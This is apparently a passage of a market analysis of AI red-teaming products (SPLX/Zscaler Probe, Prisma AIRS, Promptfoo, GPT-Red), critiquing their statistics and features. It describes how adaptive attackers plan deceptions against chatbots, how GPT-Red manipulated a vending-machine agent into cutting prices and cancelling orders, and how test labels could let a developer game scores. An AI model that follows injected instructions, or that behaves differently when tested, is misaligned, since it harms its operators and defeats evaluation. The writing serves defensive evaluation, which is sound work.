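Zscaler credits its "red teaming experts" and does not mention SPLX, but the data almost certainly came from SPLX's software. Several probes, including Competitor Check, Intentional Misuse and Off Topic, have the same names as those in *Business Alignment*, a page of SPLX's product manual. The attack strategies and main categories also match. The report came out less than three months after Zscaler bought SPLX, which would have left little time to build a separate system with identical labels.

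The most quoted result is 16 minutes, the median time to the first critical failure. The fastest system failed in one second, and 90% had failed within 1 hour and 27 minutes. CIO Dive reported these figures correctly. Underhill (2026), in *Zscaler Finds Critical AI Security Gaps Across Enterprises*, wrote "as little as 16 minutes", which makes the median sound like the fastest time. Zscaler had made the same mistake in *ThreatLabz AI Security 2026* (2026), a version for Australia and New Zealand that elsewhere labels the figure a median.

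These times depend partly on the testing software. A scan will reach a failure sooner if it sends messages faster or starts with the probes the system handles worst, so the times are a poor guide to how long a human attacker would need.

Zscaler also found at least one critical vulnerability in every system, but with so many attacks, any other result would be surprising. A system that stopped 499 out of every 500 attacks would still have a 98% chance of failing at least once in 2,000. If the detectors raised a false alarm once in 500 test cases, even a system that resisted every attack would probably appear to fail. Zscaler gives neither an error rate for the detectors nor a definition of "critical". The first test found a critical problem in 72% of the companies, which is more informative because a large number of attempts cannot explain it so easily.

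One chart in the report must contain a mistake. It gives the same sample size, 135,443, for each of eight attack strategies, which adds up to more than a million attacks, about five times the report's total. Zscaler concludes from the chart that the simplest strategy, a single message, works best, with a 60% success rate. But it does not say whether it used every strategy for the same probes, and single messages may have done well because Zscaler used them more often in easy tests.

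The companies were not a random sample either. Zscaler does not say how it chose them or whether customers were already using the systems. Some of the systems may have been unfinished products that developers were testing because they expected problems.

Zscaler summarised the results by saying that most company AI systems "can be breached in just 16 minutes". The probes with the highest failure rates were bias, at 49%, and off-topic replies, at 47%. The rates for privacy violations and phishing were 33% and 30%. Biased and off-topic replies are worth fixing, but they don't give an attacker access to a company's data.

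## Where does SPLX stand among sellers of AI red teaming?

SPLX's software is now one of Zscaler's products, so SPLX no longer competes as a separate company. Larger companies have also bought, or agreed to buy, several other companies that sold similar tests. Palmer (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, described buying AI specialists as a theme of much of the year.

### Who sells the tests

A bank that wants someone to attack its chatbot as a test could hire a specialist startup, or it could get the tests as part of a wider platform from a large security company such as Zscaler or Palo Alto Networks. Investors still back the specialists. HiddenLayer, of Austin, Texas, raised $100 million in September 2026, according to *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* (Arghire, 2026).

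A company's developers could also run a free, open-source tool such as Promptfoo. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that more than 350,000 developers had used it since they started the company in 2024, and that teams at over a quarter of the Fortune 500 rely on it. Some of those teams may be a single developer using the free version. Even so, SPLX probably had a much smaller reach, since it boasted of gaining five Fortune 500 customers in three months.

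Finally, AI laboratories test their own models before release, though not what the bank adds to them.

An AI laboratory can also become a seller of red teaming. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it was buying Promptfoo and would build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, OpenAI's platform for businesses that run AI agents. OpenAI promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source tool. It did not disclose a price, but SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* cites a reported valuation of $86 million in July 2025.

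### Why large companies bought specialists

CrowdStrike agreed in November 2026 to buy two AI companies, Dreadnode and Fiddler, to address risks that ordinary security software misses, according to *CrowdStrike moves to acquire Fiddler and Dreadnode* (Otto, 2026). Such software looks for intruders and faulty code, but an AI agent with a valid login and only approved tools can still make a bad decision or report work it never did. Dreadnode automatically attacks AI systems before release, and Fiddler records and explains what agents do in use.

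Other buyers had similar aims. Fortinet, a network security company, bought Virtue AI for automated testing and protection of running systems, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Fortinet Acquires Virtue AI to Expand AI Runtime Security* (2026). The same month, Anaconda, which supplies software to data scientists, bought Enkrypt AI for its security and compliance tools, as reported in SecurityInfoWatch's *Anaconda Acquires Enkrypt AI to Expand AI Security and Governance Platform* (2026).

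There is also a commercial reason. A test produces a list of weaknesses, and a company that also sells guardrails can offer to block them. In a January press release, Zscaler's chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, said that business leaders wanted "a comprehensive solution - not more point products" (Zscaler, 2026). Point products are tools that do one job. Chaudhry has an interest in saying this because Zscaler sells a comprehensive product, but a bank with dozens of suppliers may well agree with him.

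SPLX was one of the cheaper acquisitions. Otto cites a Wall Street Journal report that CrowdStrike is paying $95 million for Dreadnode and $400 million for Fiddler, whereas Zscaler paid $40.6 million for SPLX a year earlier.

CrowdStrike later agreed to buy Zscaler as well. If both deals close, it will own two products that do much the same job. Otto says Dreadnode's platform runs more than 100 known attack methods, but this number cannot be compared with Zscaler's 5,000 simulated attacks because one method can produce many attacks. CrowdStrike may not want to maintain both products for long, so a company that signed up with SPLX in 2025 should ask which one it will be using in 2027.

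### Probe, Prisma AIRS and Promptfoo

Palo Alto Networks sells its red teaming as part of Prisma AIRS, its AI security platform. On paper it resembles SPLX's Probe closely, while Promptfoo differs mainly in being open:

| | Probe | Prisma AIRS | Promptfoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can test | Models, applications and agents, using text, images, voice and files | Models, applications and agents, using text and files | Models, applications and agents, using text and other media |
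| How it produces attacks | A language model works from a database of known attacks | A fixed library, an attacking model that adapts, or the customer's own prompts | "Plugins" write attacks and "strategies" decide how to deliver them |
| What is public | User manual | User manual | User manual and source code |
| After it finds a weakness | Suggested fixes, a rewritten system prompt and draft guardrail settings | Suggested guardrail settings and other fixes | A list of results with reasons for each verdict |

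The two commercial products differ in how they reach a private application. Palo Alto Networks' *Targets* describes how Prisma AIRS connects to systems that are not on the public internet. The customer runs a small program inside its own network that opens an outgoing connection, so the firewall doesn't have to allow incoming ones. Zscaler tells customers whose connection fails to check that the target is accessible through the internet. A bank with a staff-only chatbot might therefore find Prisma AIRS easier to connect.

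Palo Alto Networks also labels every test message, which lets security staff tell tests from real attacks. However, a developer who wanted a good score could use the same label to treat tests differently.

Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2025) describes two separate scans that the company offers. One uses a proprietary library of prepared attacks, and in the other a language model adapts its attacks as it goes. *An Automated Approach to Red Teaming Language Models and AI Applications*, a post by nramanan and sdrolia on the company's community blog, explains how such an adaptive attack works. The software first exchanges harmless messages with the target to learn what it does and what it refuses. It then sets a goal, plans a deception and writes the message. After assessing the reply, it uses the result to plan the next attempt. A specially modified model generates the goals, and the plans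 are of a kind that an ordinary model would refuse to write.

This is close to SPLX's Tree of Attack. The main difference is that Probe relies on the customer's description of the target for reconnaissance, whereas Prisma AIRS can also question the target. If the customer leaves something out of the description, such as a forgotten connection to the payment system, Prisma AIRS is more likely to find it.

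SPLX and Palo Alto Networks both give scores from 0 to 100, but the scales appear to run in opposite directions. Palo Alto Networks describes its score as a measure of susceptibility to attack, so an 85 would be bad there but good in SPLX's Probe. According to Palo Alto Networks' *New Features* (2026), its software matches each risk to a guardrail setting, but the customer has to create the new security profile by hand. Probe can send its draft settings directly to Zscaler's guardrail product.

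Outsiders can read Promptfoo's code and check how it writes attacks and judges replies. In *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming*, a consultant at the security firm NVISO tried Promptfoo on a chatbot he had built to be vulnerable. The chatbot could look up the weather, fetch company documents and send email. An ordinary user was allowed only to look up the weather, but no code enforced that rule; the application only told the model who the user was and what that user could do.

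Promptfoo reported that 93.33% of the test cases passed. The consultant read the replies and found one successful attack that the software had missed, which lowered the pass rate to 86.66%. One test case changed the rate by 6.67 points, so there must have been 15 in all, and the software had caught one of two successful attacks. When he added a strategy that refines each attack over several attempts, the corrected pass rate fell to 73.3%, which means four attacks succeeded instead of two. With 15 test cases, the increase could easily be chance.

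The grader missed one of the two breaks in NVISO's test. Two breaks are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the miss shows why somebody should read the passes as well as the failures. The test results also can't be used to rank the three products, since NVISO tried only one. A bank choosing between them would have to run all three on the same chatbot and have people check a sample of the verdicts.

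The best fix for NVISO's chatbot would be a permission check in its code that blocks ordinary users' requests from fetching documents, regardless of the model's output. Rewriting the system prompt or adding a guardrail would only make the attack harder.

### Reports for regulators and boards

Companies also buy these tests because their board, an auditor or a large customer may want evidence that a chatbot is safe. OpenAI cited the need for clear testing records as one reason to buy Promptfoo, and in January 2026 Palo Alto Networks added a PDF report for executives who don't want to read the technical results.

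Many reports match the results to published standards. In Zscaler's *Accelerating AI Initiatives with Zero Trust*, the company lists three that its software covers:

- **The OWASP Top 10** for LLM applications is a list of common weaknesses from OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security.
- **The NIST AI Risk Management Framework** is voluntary guidance from the American standards agency on how an organisation should manage the risks of its AI.
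- **The EU AI Act** is a law, with duties that depend on what an AI system is for.

Probe links each item in a standard to one or more probes. Zscaler marks the item "non-compliant" if a probe fails and "compliant" if it passes. In the manual's example, the OWASP item on leaking the system prompt is non-compliant because a Context Leakage run contains failed test cases. Customers can start a run for one standard, but it includes only the probes they have already configured. They can also write their own policy and choose which probes count towards it.

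The match is most useful with the OWASP list, because that list describes technical weaknesses, many of which a probe can look for directly. A failure is good evidence that the application has the weakness, provided the detector is right, but an application is much more likely to pass if the customer runs few tests. If a single failed test case is enough to make an item non-compliant, as the example suggests, an application that leaks its prompt in 1% of attempts has an 82% chance of being marked "compliant" after 20 independent test cases and only a 5% chance after 300.

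The other two standards mostly concern matters outside the chatbot, such as whether the bank has put someone in charge of AI risk or keeps the technical documents that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems. A tester cannot check either by sending messages to the chatbot. The NIST framework is guidance on how to manage risk, so nobody can pass it. A green mark beside a legal duty means that certain attacks failed. That may be useful evidence in a lawyer's larger file, but it does not show that the bank obeys the law.

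### The product under Zscaler

Probe is now called Zscaler AI Red Teaming, though the manual still calls the testing module Probe and refers in places to SPLX engineers. Since January 2026 it has been part of the Zscaler AI Security Suite, which also inventories a company's AI and controls which AI services its staff may use.

The biggest change is the connection to AI Guard, Zscaler's own guardrail product. Once the bank turns on the connection, it can import the Policy Generator's draft rules into AI Guard and adjust them before they take effect. Support for Amazon's guardrails came in December 2025 and for AI Guard a month later.

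Zscaler seems to have dropped SPLX's guardrails in favor of its own. In late 2025, SPLX still let customers apply a generated policy directly to an existing runtime policy, and in November it added a rule against profanity to AI Runtime Protection. The current manual has no section on that product, and the link to its set-up page is broken. Zscaler had little reason to keep two sets of guardrails, but customers who bought SPLX's in the summer of 2025 got a short-lived product.

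Zscaler developed the testing software most actively in the first months after the sale. In February and March 2026, it added direct connections to agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Agentforce, Glean and Amazon Bedrock. From April to July, its published updates list only new model benchmarks, though it may have been doing other work it did not announce there. In April it joined an OpenAI programme that gives security companies access to specialised models, and SiliconANGLE's *How Zscaler and OpenAI turn zero-trust security into an AI accelerator* (2026) lists AI Red Teaming among the products Zscaler wants to strengthen with those models.

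Lagonsin (2026), in *Zscaler extends AI Guard to inspect audio before tools*, reported on 2 December that AI Guard can now check recordings of meetings and customer calls for sensitive information and hidden instructions before an AI tool processes them. Probe could already attack through voice messages, so customers can now use products from the same company to test for weakness to these attacks and to block them.

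### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a model it had trained solely to attack other models. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) calls the training method self-play. GPT-Red and a group of defending models trained at the same time on realistic situations in which an attacker controls, for example, part of a web page or the text of an email. GPT-Red earned a reward when an attack worked. The defenders earned one for resisting the attack and still finishing their task, so they could not earn it by refusing everything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks. OpenAI used about as much computing power for this as for some of its largest post-training runs.

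OpenAI then compared GPT-Red with human red teamers attacking GPT-5.1 in situations GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the situations and the people in 13%. SPLX's argument that software finds threats people miss lacked a trial like this. But OpenAI does not report whether the two sides had the same amount of time or number of attempts. The result is also weak evidence about Probe, which uses a language model with instructions and a database of attacks. When OpenAI compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 instructed to attack, on ten attempts to steal data from a coding agent, GPT-Red succeeded more often and used less text.

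Outside sellers can't rent GPT-Red, because OpenAI keeps it for internal use, but they do have to test the models it helped train. One type of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, worked more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and works less than 10% of the time on GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol also fails on only 0.05% of what OpenAI calls GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. A seller whose database consists mainly of published tricks will find less and less to report on such a model.

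Even at a 0.05% success rate per attempt, an attacker who made 2,000 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The figure also measures resistance to the attacker the model trained against, and another attacker might do better. Companies that use models from other laboratories cannot assume they get the same protection.

GPT-Red's attack on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office shows more clearly what is left for outside sellers. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then attacked the real agent. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50 too, and cancel another customer's order. The damage was possible because the agent had the power to do all this. Its owner could have limited price cuts, or required a person to approve them, without changing the model.

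An AI lab can train a model to be less likely to follow instructions in an email, but it hasn't seen a particular bank's documents and doesn't know which tools and accounts the bank's agent is allowed to use. SPLX set out to automate tests of how an agent works with these. OpenAI will compete for this work too once Promptfoo's tests are part of Frontier.
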